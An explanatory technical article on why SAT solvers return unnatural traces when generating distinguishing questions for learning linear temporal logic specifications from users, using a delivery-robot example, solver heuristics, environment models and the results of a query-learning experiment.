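# Unnatural solver-generated traces in specification queries, and how to make them natural

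## How a solver produces a question about a specification

A formal specification describes, in a mathematical language, which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Engineers use specifications to verify programs, monitor running systems and give robots their tasks. Writing one requires training in logic, which most people who know what the system should do have never had. One line of research therefore tries to learn the specification from its future user. A program proposes candidate formulas, shows the user example behaviours, and keeps the formulas that agree with the user's answers. The examples usually come from a SAT solver, a general-purpose program for solving logical constraints, or from a similar search. Such a search can return any behaviour that meets the constraints, and often returns one that nobody would see in practice, such as a robot picking up a parcel and delivering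 it in the same instant.

### Traces and temporal formulas

The program represents a behaviour as a trace, which is a sequence of steps, each listing the basic facts or events that hold at that step. For a delivery robot with two events, pickup (p) and deliver (d), the trace "pickup; deliver" has a pickup at step 1 and a delivery at step 2. The definition also allows a step to contain both events or neither, so two events give four possible steps and 64 traces of length three.

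Linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs, adds operators about time to the ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then" (written →). Pnueli's traces run for ever. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the usual definitions for traces that end:

| Formula | Holds at a step when | Example, read from step 1 |
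|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ holds at that step and at every later one | G(not p): the robot never picks anything up |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at that step or at some later one | F d: a delivery happens at some point |
| X φ (next) | there is a next step, and φ holds there | X d: step 2 contains a delivery |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at that step or at some later one, and φ holds at every step before that | (not p) U d: a delivery comes, and no pickup comes before it |

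A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 1. The formula then accepts the trace; otherwise it rejects it.

Some of these operators are easy to misread. "Eventually" includes the present. De Giacomo and Vardi paraphrase G(ψ → F φ) with the word "later", but their formal definition also allows φ to hold at the same step as ψ. "Next" fails at the last step because no step follows it. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) uses the example of a delivery agent that must charge at the step right after every low-battery warning, G(low → X charge). Any trace that ends on a warning violates this requirement, whatever happened earlier. On an infinite trace, G F d means that the deliveries never stop, but on a finite trace it means only that the last step contains a delivery.

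Two candidate formulas for the robot come from *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026). Candidate A, G(p → F d), means that whenever a pickup occurs, a delivery occurs eventually. Candidate B, G(p → X(not p U d)), means that every pickup is followed by a later delivery, with no other pickup in between. In the paper, B is the requirement that a simulated user has in mind, and A is the formal version of a hint from that user. In conversation, either could pass for "deliver what you pick up", but a robot that collects several parcels before it delivers any can satisfy A and violates B.

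### Judging without writing

Few warehouse managers could produce candidate B. The designers of ASQ-IT, a tool that lets laypeople ask about the behaviour of a trained agent, gave users fill-in patterns because they thought general finite-trace logic would be too hard to learn. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that participants who phrased their own queries in plain language did so at very different levels of detail, and often too ambiguously for a formal system to use.

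A learner needs examples of both right and wrong behaviour, but Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020) point out in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* that a user can easily show a robot doing the task and gets confused when asked to show how not to do it. It is easier for the user to judge a finished example. The manager can watch the robot take a second parcel before delivering the first and say whether that is all right, without using a formula.

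Fionda and colleagues treat a formula as a classifier, a function that assigns 1 or 0 to every trace of a given length. The manager's label, accept or reject, is the value of another such function, the one in the manager's head, and the learner searches for a formula that computes it. This assumes that the function in the manager's head has a value for every trace a program might generate. The assumption is plausible for "pickup; deliver", but much less so for a pickup and a delivery at the same instant, because the manager has never had a reason to form a view about that case.

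### The query loop

With these pieces, learning by questions is a short loop:

1. Keep as candidate specifications only the formulas that agree with every label so far.
2. Pick two of them, A and B.
3. Form the distinguishing condition: (A and not B) or (B and not A). A trace that meets it is a distinguishing trace, which one candidate accepts and the other rejects.
4. Fix a trace length and translate the condition into a Boolean formula, one with true/false variables and no time in it.
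5. Run a SAT solver on that formula. If a satisfying assignment exists, decode it into a trace. If none exists, try a greater length, up to some bound.
6. Show the trace to the person, record the label, discard every candidate that disagrees with it, and start again.

LtlTalk, the tool of Gavran and colleagues, uses this condition with a solver related to SAT solvers that can also optimise, whereas Roy and Huang's learner finds its traces by breadth-first search or with automata. In every version, an answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas, since they disagree about the trace. Roy and Huang prove that if the right formula is among the candidates, and the search never misses a distinguishing trace that exists, the learner asks fewer questions than there are candidates that differ in meaning. In practice it asks far fewer, because one answer can eliminate many formulas at once.

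The loop treats every label as correct and never restores a discarded formula, so one wrong label can permanently eliminate the right specification. Any trace that distinguishes A from B is enough to rule one of them out, however bizarre it looks, as long as the person labels it correctly.

### From two formulas to one trace

Suppose that the person has so far accepted "pickup; deliver". Both candidates accept it too, so both survive, and the learner needs a trace that separates them. Fix the length at three. Each event at each step becomes one Boolean variable: p₁, p₂, p₃ for the pickups and d₁, d₂, d₃ for the deliveries. Every assignment of true and false to these six variables corresponds to exactly one trace of length three, and every such trace to one assignment. The temporal operators then unfold into plain logic:

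- A becomes (p₁ → d₁ or d₂ or d₃) and (p₂ → d₂ or d₃) and (p₃ → d₃).
- B becomes (p₁ → d₂ or (not p₂ and d₃)) and (p₂ → d₃) and (not p₃).

The last part of B comes from the rule about "next". No delivery can come after a pickup at step 3, so B forbids a pickup at that step. B is also strictly stronger than A, because every later delivery counts as an eventual one. The "B and not A" half of the distinguishing condition therefore has no solutions, and every question that can separate the two formulas is a trace that A accepts and B rejects.

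Writing everything out like this becomes unwieldy as traces get longer and formulas more deeply nested. *LTL on Finite and Process Traces* (Fionda and Greco, 2018) instead adds a variable for each subformula at each step, which is true exactly when the subformula holds there. Local rules relate each step to the next. "F d" holds at step i if d holds at step i, or if i is not the last step and "F d" holds at step i+1. "G φ" holds at step i if φ holds there and either i is the last step or "G φ" holds at step i+1. "Until" has a similar rule. Further variables mark where the trace ends, so that one Boolean formula covers every length up to a bound m. The paper's program starts with m = 1, doubles m whenever the solver finds no solution, and decodes the solution it finds into a trace.

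The approach comes from bounded model checking, which searches for a system run of limited length that breaks a specification. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* (2006) gives one translation of this search into SAT for infinite runs. Deciding whether any finite trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than SAT, but bounding the trace's length makes the problem NP-complete, the same level of difficulty as SAT.

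A SAT solver takes a formula over true/false variables and decides whether some assignment makes it true. No known method is fast on every input, but modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables, as Neider and Gavran (2018) note in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*. When satisfying assignments exist, the solver returns one of them. The problem definition does not rank solutions, so the solver's internal heuristics determine which one it returns. For most purposes, any solution is enough. Neider and Gavran use a solver to construct a formula that fits a set of labelled examples, and remark that any satisfying assignment will do. Similarly, an engineer hunting for a bug needs only one failing run. But when the solver is used to produce a question for a person, that person has to make sense of the particular assignment it found, called the witness.

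Say the solver sets p₁, p₂ and d₃ to true and everything else to false. Decoded, the witness is "pickup; pickup; deliver". Each candidate imposes a condition wherever a pickup occurs, so the check goes step by step:

| Step | Event | A: F d holds here? | B: X(not p U d) holds here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pickup | yes, delivery at step 3 | no, another pickup at step 2 comes before any delivery |
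| 2 | pickup | yes, delivery at step 3 | yes, delivery at step 3 |
| 3 | deliver | no pickup, nothing to check | no pickup, nothing to check |

A accepts the trace, and B rejects it only because of step 1. If the person accepts a robot that collects two parcels before a delivery, B is eliminated. If the person rejects it, A is eliminated, along with any other candidate that allows the double pickup, such as G(p → F X d), which only requires the delivery to come at a strictly later step. Roy and Huang's learner discarded that formula when its simulated user rejected this same trace.

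The trace "pickup; pickup; deliver" makes a good, short question. Of the 64 traces of length three, 23 satisfy the distinguishing condition, and this is the only one with at most one event per step. In each of the other 22, the robot picks up and delivers simultaneously at some point. For example, in one trace it does both at step 1 and then nothing for two steps. Logically, all 23 are equally good answers to the solver's problem, so the solver could have returned any of them.

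### Three senses of "natural"

Most people would call those 22 traces unnatural, but the word can refer to several different problems, and a trace can have one without the others.

One complaint about a trace is that it cannot happen. A trace is feasible if it can occur in the modelled environment, and free if it is under no such restriction. Feasibility therefore depends on the model. Fionda and Greco study process traces, which have exactly one event at each step. Under that rule, "pickup; pickup; deliver" is the only feasible trace of the 23. If the model also limits the robot's gripper to one parcel, that trace is infeasible too.

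A trace can also be feasible but atypical, meaning that it is improbable under a model of ordinary or demonstrated behaviour. If the robot has a tray with room for five parcels but has only ever carried one at a time in its building, the double pickup is feasible and easy to understand, but nobody who works there has seen it.

A trace is readable if a person can grasp and judge it quickly. The robot's log for a whole working day, with one double pickup around step 200, may be feasible and typical but too long to work as a question. A trace can also be easy to read but infeasible. The shortest trace that separates A from B has a single step containing both a pickup and a delivery, which is infeasible in most buildings. A accepts this trace because "eventually" includes the current step, and B rejects it because there is no later step.

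A fully natural trace is feasible, typical and readable. Existing tools tend to aim for only some of these properties. LtlTalk, for example, requires its traces to obey the rules of the robot's world and favors short traces in simple worlds. This makes them feasible and readable, but not necessarily typical. The remedies also target different properties. Constraints on the environment make traces feasible. Minimizing traces and removing detail that does not affect the question make them more readable, but sometimes less feasible or typical. Sampling many traces, or biasing the search towards demonstrations, is meant to make them typical.

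## Why the returned trace looks odd

Of the 23 traces of length three that separate candidates A and B, 22 have the robot picking up and delivering at the same instant. The returned trace looks odd partly because the solver chooses among the 23 by rules that have nothing to do with warehouses. In addition, A and B agree on almost everything an ordinary robot does, so there is hardly an ordinary trace to choose, and the Boolean formula contains no rule against simultaneous events. These causes need different remedies. Choosing uniformly among the 23 traces would still produce a simultaneous pickup and delivery 22 times out of 23 on average.

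### How a solver arrives at one solution

Nearly all modern SAT solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. The solver receives the problem as a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables and negated variables, and looks for an assignment that makes every clause true. Shaw and Meel, in *Designing New Phase Selection Heuristics*, divide the search into four steps, which the solver repeats:

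1. Decision. The solver picks a variable that has no value yet and guesses one. The value it tries first is the variable's polarity, also called its phase.
2. Propagation. If the guess leaves some clause with only one way to come true, the solver sets the remaining variable accordingly. That may determine further variables.
3. Conflict analysis. If some clause can no longer come true, the solver works out which guesses caused the trouble and adds a new clause that rules out the combination.
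4. Backtracking. The solver takes back one or more guesses and carries on.

The search ends when every variable has a value and every clause is true. It also ends if a conflict arises that doesn't depend on any guess, because then there is no solution.

Suppose the solver is given "A and not B", the half of the robot's distinguishing condition that has solutions, at length three. It decides the variables in the order d₁, d₂, d₃, p₁, p₂, p₃ and always guesses false. After three guesses, the trace has no deliveries. A must accept the trace, so propagation rules out every pickup. But B accepts any trace without pickups, and the condition requires B to reject. From this conflict the solver learns the clause "d₁ or d₂ or d₃", undoes its last guess and sets d₃ to true. It then guesses that steps 1 and 2 have no pickup. Now only a pickup at step 3 can make B reject the trace, so propagation sets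 p₃ to true. The decoded trace has two empty steps, then a pickup and a delivery together in the third.

Other orders and other first guesses lead the same search to different traces:

| Order of decisions | First guess | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁, d₂, d₃, p₁, p₂, p₃ | false | nothing | nothing | pickup and delivery |
| p₃, p₂, p₁, d₃, d₂, d₁ | false | pickup and delivery | nothing | nothing |
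| d₁, d₂, p₃, then the rest in any order | false | pickup | pickup | delivery |
| any | true | pickup and delivery | pickup and delivery | pickup and delivery |

The third row is the good question from the previous section, and the solver reaches it only because of how the variables happen to be numbered. Real solvers revise the variable order as they run, mostly favoring variables involved in recent conflicts, but a formula this small produces few conflicts.

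The first guess varies between solvers. *Better Decision Heuristics in CDCL through Local Search and Target Phases* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that the 2005 version of MiniSat, a small and widely copied solver, always guessed false, whereas CaDiCaL and Kissat, two strong recent solvers, start from true. If the solver tries false first, events that nothing requires tend to be absent and the robot stands still for most of the trace, while a solver that tries true first may have the robot do everything at every step.

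Guessing false does not guarantee the fewest events. In *Minimum true variables*, a thread on MiniSat's mailing list, mkber... (2017) asked whether the solver was designed to set as few variables as possible to true. Michael Tautschnig replied that by default it tries false when it first decides a variable, and Allen Van Gelder warned that some other solution might have fewer true variables. For example, given the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃)", a solver that starts by setting x₁ to false must make both x₂ and x₃ true, although making x₁ alone true would have been enough. The effect also depends on what the encoder made each variable mean. If a variable means "the gripper is empty", a solver that tries false first will tend to return traces in which the gripper is full.

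Solver designers choose these rules for speed. Shaw and Meel ran a competition-winning solver on 400 formulas and varied how it guessed after backtracking by a single level. It solved 237 formulas when it reused old values, 237 when it always guessed false, and 239 when it guessed at random. (Random guessing throughout was worse, at 222.) These three rules performed almost equally well, but each could give the reader a different trace.

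Random guesses would at least remove the fixed preference, but they do not make all solutions equally likely. Ermon, Gomes and Selman (2012), in *Uniform Solution Sampling Using a Constraint Solver As an Oracle*, show this with the formula "x₁ or x₂", which has three solutions. Let the solver pick the first variable by a coin toss, and guess each value by another. If it starts with x₁ and guesses true, the clause is already true, and x₂ gets a coin toss of its own. If it guesses false, propagation sets x₂ to true. The probabilities are:

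| Solution | If x₁ comes first | If x₂ comes first | Overall | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both true | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| only x₁ true | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| only x₂ true | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/3 |

Propagation favors the solutions with a single true variable, because a false guess leads straight to one of them. If the solver guesses variables in a fixed order and tries false first, it always returns the solution with x₁ false and x₂ true. Ermon and colleagues point out that guessing each value as often as it occurs among the solutions could correct the bias, but that frequency is often what people want to estimate from the samples. Near-uniform samplers address the bias in other ways.

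All this supports Danas, Nelson and colleagues, who in *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* call such solutions "arbitrary" and say that they reflect the algorithm's internal details. Even the order of the clauses, which has no logical meaning, affects the solution. *Bypassing the Combinatorial Explosion* (2012), on testing families of software products, reports that the solver's ordering of clauses and literals determines which products it returns and in what sequence. In *Toward Satisfiability Modulo Realizability* (2026), Krapivin, Przybocki and Heule exploit this by shuffling the clauses and rerunning the solver, which gives them a different solution each time.

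### Why the next trace may resemble the last

A learner may need a second trace for the same two candidates, perhaps because the person didn't understand the first. The easiest way to get one is to add a blocking clause, which excludes exactly the solution already found. In the terms of *Implementing Efficient All Solutions SAT Solvers* (2015), if the solver has set x₁, x₂ and x₃ to false, the blocking clause is "x₁ or x₂ or x₃". Changing any one of these values makes the clause true. After the robot's "nothing; nothing; pickup and delivery", the solver may therefore return the same trace with a delivery added at step 1.

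Phase saving makes such a near-copy more likely. Most solvers store each variable's last value and reuse it as the next guess for that variable. The original purpose was to keep useful partial work when the solver backtracks a long way. But after a solution is blocked, the stored values still describe it, so the solver's guesses tend to rebuild it until the blocking clause forces a change.

Nadel's *Generating Diverse Solutions in SAT* has the best measurement of the effect, on 66 formulas from hardware verification at Intel with an average of 213,047 variables. In an addendum, Nadel compares two ways of randomizing a solver that keeps running from one solution to the next. The first randomizes a variable's polarity only at its first decision after each solution and otherwise keeps the solver's default. Ten solutions found this way differed on 8.3 percent of the variables, averaged over all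 pairs of solutions. The second randomizes the polarity at every decision, which in effect switches phase saving off, and its solutions differed on 19 percent. The first method was about three times as fast at producing 100 solutions, which is a practical reason to leave phase saving on. The comparison probably understates the effect, since even the first method is more random than an unmodified solver.

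Other reports agree, but they are based more on experience than on measurement. Krapivin and colleagues say that an enumeration tool built on CaDiCaL can list thousands or millions of solutions to their problems, most of them very similar to one another. Kaltenecker, Grebhahn and colleagues, in *Distance-Based Sampling of Software Configuration Spaces*, explain that solvers typically search near the solution they have just found, so the sampled software configurations form clusters. The review *Learning Software Configuration Spaces* (2019) makes the same point. *Evolutionary Diversity Optimisation in Constructing Satisfying Assignments* (2023) makes a weaker claim, that blocking one solution after another in MiniSat "only sometimes" gives a diverse set.

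*Reducing Chaos in SAT-like Search* (Abío, Deters and colleagues, 2011) describes the opposite complaint from industrial users. When they added a constraint or two to a finished timetable and ran the solver again, they got a completely different timetable. On 40 sports and course timetabling problems, the new solution was typically more than ten times as far from the old one as necessary. For one tournament with about 3,000 variables, the solver changed roughly 400 of them, although a valid schedule existed that changed only 12. Replaying the old decisions up to the first conflict hardly helped.

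The two findings are compatible because Nadel's solver ran continuously and kept its stored values, whereas Abío and colleagues restarted from scratch. The raw distances are hard to compare across problems. Four hundred changes out of 3,000 is only 13 percent, but in any tournament schedule, most variables of the form "these two teams meet in this week" are false, so two schedules with almost nothing in common still agree on most variables. Newer solvers such as CaDiCaL and Kissat regularly overwrite the stored values with their opposites, with random values or with the result of a separate search, which weakens the last solution's influence if the search runs long enough.

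Near-copies are therefore mainly a risk when a tool uses one running solver to generate several traces for the same pair of candidates. If the tool builds a fresh formula for each new pair, the solver has no stored values to copy, and each question need not resemble the previous one.

### Formulas that agree on ordinary behaviour

The solver can only choose from the traces on which two candidates disagree, and this set can be strange in itself. A and B agree not only on "pickup; deliver" but also on a robot that makes ten deliveries one after another, and on one that picks up a parcel and never delivers it. The table counts all the traces on which they disagree:

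| Length | All traces | Distinguishing traces | Of these, with no simultaneous events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 64 | 23 | 1 |
| 4 | 256 | 103 | 7 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 451 | 33 |

Of the 29 distinguishing traces up to length three, only "pickup; pickup; deliver" looks ordinary. Allowing longer traces helps little, because the share of distinguishing traces without simultaneous events peaks at about 7 percent at length five and then declines.

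Most of the strange traces arise because "eventually" includes the present in this logic. Replacing A with G(p → F X d), which requires a strictly later delivery, leaves only two of the 23 distinguishing traces of length three. These are "pickup; pickup; deliver" and the same trace with an extra delivery at step 1. To judge the other 21, the manager in effect had to decide how to define "eventually", having said only that the robot should deliver what it picks up.

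Odd traces are to be expected because people label behaviour they know. The surviving formulas therefore tend to agree on familiar behaviour and differ on edge cases: the last step, simultaneous events, or a condition that never applies. But they are guaranteed to agree only on the traces the person has labelled, so after a single label two candidates can still differ on something ordinary. The formula F d, "a delivery happens at some point", also accepts "pickup; deliver". At length three it disagrees with A on 15 traces, 7 of which have no simultaneous events. One of these is "pickup; deliver; pickup". To label it, a person must decide whether the robot may end its shift with a parcel on board, which any warehouse manager could do.

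The common complaint that solvers return bizarre examples is therefore true of only some questions. At length three, ordinary-looking traces make up 1 in 23 of the possible questions for A against B, 1 in 2 once "eventually" excludes the present, and 7 in 15 for A against F d. Questions also probably get stranger as the loop goes on, because the early answers settle the ordinary disagreements. This is a deduction from how the loop works, and an experiment would have to confirm it.

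### Facts missing from the formula

The manager knows that the robot needs time to carry a parcel from one place to another, but the solver uses only the clauses it is given, so it can return a trace that breaks any rule nobody wrote down. The effect of one missing rule grows quickly with the length of the trace. If the only impossible thing is a pickup and a delivery in the same step, 27 of the 64 free traces of length three are feasible, but only about 3 in 1,000 are feasible at length 20.

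In an extreme case from geometry, Krapivin and colleagues wanted to place 23 points in the plane so that no seven formed a convex heptagon and no six formed a convex hexagon with no points inside it. Their Boolean variables record, for every three points, whether the left-to-right path through them turns clockwise or counterclockwise. The clauses include some consistency rules that all real points obey, but these rules also admit patterns that no set of points can produce. For n points, the number of admitted patterns grows roughly like 2^(n²), while the number of real ones grows only like 2^(n log n). Nearly all admitted patterns are therefore impossible, and the complete set of rules is almost certainly too large to write out as clauses.

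The solver needed only minutes to find a pattern that met every written condition. The researchers then tried to find actual points for more than 37,000 such patterns and failed every time. Their point-finding program can miss an arrangement that exists, so this does not prove that all 37,000 were impossible. Suitable sets of points do exist, though, and the researchers found over a thousand after changing their method. The robot's case is much easier to fix, since a single clause per step can forbid simultaneous events. But the geometry example shows that when constraints leave something out, meeting them all can be far from enough to make a result possible.

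Kaltenecker and colleagues cite a similar figure from software configuration. In experiments on the Linux kernel, whose build options depend on one another in complicated ways, a million random settings of the options included no valid configuration. A solver could respect those dependencies because someone had already written them down, but for a warehouse, somebody has to write the environment constraints first.

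Those constraints can rule out impossible traces, but they have no natural way to mark a possible trace as rare, because each clause is either true or false. If a routine delivery and a day on which the robot makes twelve pickups before its first delivery both satisfy the clauses, they are equally good solutions for the solver. To rank one above the other, the solver needs a weight or a probability from outside the logic.

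### When nothing happens

All of these causes contribute to one kind of odd trace. Suppose the learner has to separate A, "whenever a pickup occurs, a delivery occurs eventually", from F d. At every length, the trace in which nothing happens separates them. It violates F d because it has no delivery, and it satisfies A because it has no pickup. A solver that guesses false first returns this trace immediately, whatever the order of the variables, and no clause encodes the fact that a working robot normally picks something up.

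Researchers in model checking, the automatic verification of systems against specifications, call this vacuous satisfaction. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (1999) uses a rule of the same shape as A, that every request eventually leads to a grant. A system that never sends a request satisfies this rule vacuously, and a vacuous pass may hide a mistake in the model or the specification. For a limited class of formulas, Beer and colleagues had earlier proposed that the verifier should support a positive result with an "interesting witness", a run that satisfies the rule and contains a request. The 1999 paper extends the idea to a much richer temporal logic and tests whether every part of the formula affects the outcome.

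The same demand improves the robot's question. Any trace that contains a pickup and satisfies A must also contain a delivery, so it can't violate F d. If the learner requires a pickup, the solver must therefore use the other half of the distinguishing condition and return a trace that satisfies F d but violates A, such as "pickup; deliver; pickup".

The choice between the two questions matters because many managers, if asked whether a robot that does nothing all day is acceptable, would think of what they paid for it and say no. B also accepts the idle trace vacuously, so that answer would eliminate both A and B. It would leave F d, which a robot can satisfy by making one delivery and then keeping the parcels it picks up for the rest of the day.

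## Restricting questions to what can happen

The most direct way to keep a solver from returning impossible traces is to forbid them in the formula it solves. For the delivery robot at length three, banning simultaneous events adds the clause "not p₁ or not d₁" and the equivalent clauses for steps 2 and 3. For A against B, this leaves "pickup; pickup; deliver" as the only solution, so the order of the variables and the solver's polarity no longer affect the result.

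Process mining, which reconstructs how an organisation works from its event logs, routinely uses process traces, which follow the stricter rule that exactly one event happens at each step. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) gives the names "Declare assumption" and "simplicity assumption" for this rule. The rule also shrinks the search. With ten possible events, an unrestricted step can be any of 1,024 combinations of events, while a step under this rule has only ten possibilities.

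### Adding a model of the world

One rule rarely excludes every impossible trace. If the learner adopts the process-mining rule and compares A with F d, the idle trace becomes infeasible, and the shortest trace that separates the two formulas is now "deliver; pickup", in which the robot begins by delivering a parcel it has not yet collected. To exclude that trace, the model must include whether the robot is carrying anything, which neither formula mentions.

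Let cᵢ mean that the robot holds a parcel at the start of step i. A model of a robot whose gripper holds one parcel then has three parts:

| Part | For the robot | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The gripper starts empty | not c₁ |
| Invariants | The robot picks up only with an empty gripper and delivers only with a full one | pᵢ → not cᵢ, and dᵢ → cᵢ |
| Effects of actions | A pickup fills the gripper, a delivery empties it, and otherwise it stays as it was | cᵢ₊₁ holds exactly when pᵢ holds, or cᵢ holds and dᵢ does not |

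The tool joins these conditions to the distinguishing condition with "and", as LtlTalk does with its rules for a robot's world, and gives the whole formula to the solver. The invariants now rule out simultaneous events, since the gripper cannot be both empty and full. If every step must also contain an event, the shortest question that distinguishes A from F d becomes "pickup; deliver; pickup".

However, the model leaves no question that can separate A from B. A pickup at step 1 makes c₂ true, which forbids a pickup at step 2, so "pickup; pickup; deliver" is infeasible. A SAT solver can confirm that no feasible trace of length three, or of any length up to some longer bound, separates the candidates, but showing that none exists at any length requires a different kind of search.

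### Searching through the environment

Roy and Huang describe the environment as a finite set of states with labelled transitions, and follow the two formulas through it step by step. After each step, a procedure called progression rewrites each formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. The search runs over triples, each made of an environment state and the current forms of the two formulas. It explores shorter traces before longer ones, never expands the same triple twice, and stops at the first distinguishing trace, so that trace is a shortest feasible question.

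In an environment whose only rule is at most one event per step, the successful branch for A and B looks like this:

| Trace so far | A still requires | B still requires | Verdict if the trace ended here |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | A | B | both accept |
| pickup | a delivery, and A from then on | a delivery before the next pickup, and B from then on | both reject |
| pickup; pickup | a delivery, and A from then on | the impossible | both reject |
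| pickup; pickup; deliver | A | the impossible | A accepts, B rejects |

Every other branch leads back to a triple the search has already reached. For instance, "pickup; deliver" restores the starting formulas. With the one-parcel gripper, the second pickup is unavailable, and the search runs out of new triples after two. This proves no feasible trace of any length separates A from B.

The same reasoning limits how long a question needs to be. If a trace passes through the same triple twice, cutting out the loop leaves a shorter trace that is still feasible and still separates the candidates. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) use this argument in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* for reward machines, which are small automata that track progress through a task and assign rewards. They prove that for an environment with S states and machines with at most u nodes, trajectories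 longer than S·u² add no information. For a 4×4 grid and a four-node patrol task, the bound is 256, although length 9 was enough in their experiment.

The environment can also be physical. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), a robot asked its questions by setting a dinner table and letting the participant judge the result, so every question was feasible. The program kept a probability for each candidate formula and planned the execution whose chance of being acceptable was closest to one half. After two demonstrations and three questions, all 27 participants whose data the study reports had taught the robot to set the table without errors. The program's most probable formula was exactly right for 16 of them and one clause off for another six. No group judged infeasible executions, so the study doesn't measure how much feasibility helped.

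### Roy and Huang's experiment

Roy and Huang tested their search inside a complete learner. It starts from ten labelled traces, generates all formulas up to a chosen size (as many as 5.1 million) and keeps those that agree with the labels. The smallest remaining formula becomes the hypothesis. The learner then runs the query loop on the hypothesis and each of the other remaining formulas, one at a time. If a label refutes the hypothesis, the other formula replaces it. If no trace separates the two, the learner discards the other formula without making a query.

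They compared two stopping rules. Under the exhaustive rule, the learner stops only when no surviving formula differs from the hypothesis on any trace the learner is allowed to ask about. Under the top-3 rule, the learner checks the three highest-ranked alternatives to the hypothesis in each round and stops when none of them yields a question.

Of the 36 target formulas, 20 allowed free traces. The other 16 belonged to four small simulated environments: an office where an agent visits places such as the coffee machine and the mail room, a taxi with one passenger, and two layouts of a puzzle where the agent needs a key to open a door. The teacher was a program that evaluated the target formula on every trace, so its labels were always right and no person had to make sense of an odd trace.

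The exhaustive rule found every target in every run, up to differences that no permitted trace could reveal. With smaller rivals compared first, it needed 16.2 labels on average for free traces and 12.5 in environments, counting the initial ten. Beyond the initial sample, that makes 6.2 and 2.5 questions. The two sets contain different targets, though, and only the free set includes formulas of size 7, where size counts the operators and events in a formula:

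| Size of target | Mean labels, free traces | Mean labels, environments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| 7 | 20.9 | no targets |

If the free set had the same mix of sizes as the environment set, its average would be about 14.1, which would more than halve the gap. The figure of 2.5 may also be too low. Some environment runs finished with only five labels in total, which is possible only if repeated traces in the initial ten count once. In those runs, the learner chose more questions itself than the subtraction gives. An environment can reduce the number of questions because it leaves fewer differences to settle, but this experiment doesn't measure by how much.

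The top-3 rule was much less reliable in environments. Depending on how the learner ranked the rivals, it succeeded in 64 to 100 of 100 free runs, but in 40 to 64 of 80 environment runs. Many formulas that look different are indistinguishable in an environment. In the office, the agent starts on an unmarked square, so every formula that requires it to start on a marked one rejects all feasible traces. Three such rivals at the top of the list can end the search even when a rival further down is distinguishable. When the learner ranked smaller rivals first, only 5 of 35 office runs succeeded.

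Roy and Huang also let the simulated teacher give hints, such as saying that something required was missing. When the learner used correct hints to narrow the set of formulas, the average number of labels in environments fell from 12.5 to 10.5. When it narrowed the set using incorrect hints, the exhaustive rule's successes fell from 80 runs to 43. Hints that only changed the order of comparison never stopped the exhaustive rule from finding the target.

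A run for a size-7 target took 7.9 seconds on average, but with the limit on formula size raised by one, a run needed about 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

### Differences that no feasible trace can show

Two formulas are equivalent relative to an environment if they agree on every feasible trace. In Roy and Huang's taxi example, let p mean that the passenger is in the taxi and g that the passenger has reached the destination. The formula F g requires the passenger to reach the destination at some point, while F(p and F g) requires the passenger to be in the taxi at some point and to reach the destination then or later. A free trace in which the passenger arrives without ever entering the taxi satisfies only the first formula. Nobody arrives that way in the modelled environment, so the two formulas agree on every feasible trace, and the learner discards one of them without asking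 a question.

This happens often. In environments, the learner discarded about 310 rivals per run without asking a question, compared with 14 on free traces. It returned the target formula in 85 of 100 free runs but in 30 of 80 environment runs. In the other 50 environment runs, it returned a different formula that agrees with the target on all feasible traces. Some of these formulas may be rewritings of the target, and others may disagree with it once the environment allows new traces.

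The same limit applies to learning reward machines. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes in a footnote that several machines can agree on everything an environment permits and differ elsewhere, then assumes for simplicity that only one machine fits. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) drop that assumption in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*. They point out that some of the true machine's transitions may never occur in a given environment, and prove that their method recovers the true machine up to an equivalence class.

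### Why random runs miss the mistakes

Instead of running the complete search, a learner could sample traces by letting an agent act at random. Each such run, called a rollout, is automatically feasible. But two formulas may still differ when no sampled trace separates them, and Roy and Huang's results show how misleading the lack of a separating trace can be.

The hypotheses that the top-3 rule produced were checked with rollouts. By a standard bound, if a fixed hypothesis agrees with the teacher on P random tests, then with confidence 1−δ its error rate on such tests is at most ln(1/δ)/P. Sixty passes therefore give 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most 5 percent. On free traces, 60 random tests exposed all 44 wrong hypotheses, but in environments, 60 rollouts exposed only 3 of 135. Even 300 rollouts exposed only 21: all 15 in the key-and-door puzzles, 6 of 105 in the office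 and none of 15 in the taxi.

The guarantee itself held, as the hypotheses that escaped detection had an estimated error of at most 0.2 percent over 20,000 rollouts, far below the promised 5 percent. At an error of 0.2 percent, a wrong hypothesis would pass 60 tests about 89 percent of the time and 300 tests about 55 percent of the time. The errors are probably this small because random agents rarely complete their tasks. A taxi that takes about ten random actions will rarely deliver its passenger, so even a formula that rejects every trace would agree with "deliver the passenger" on nearly all rollouts, though it would wrongly reject the traces of a taxi that does deliver its passenger.

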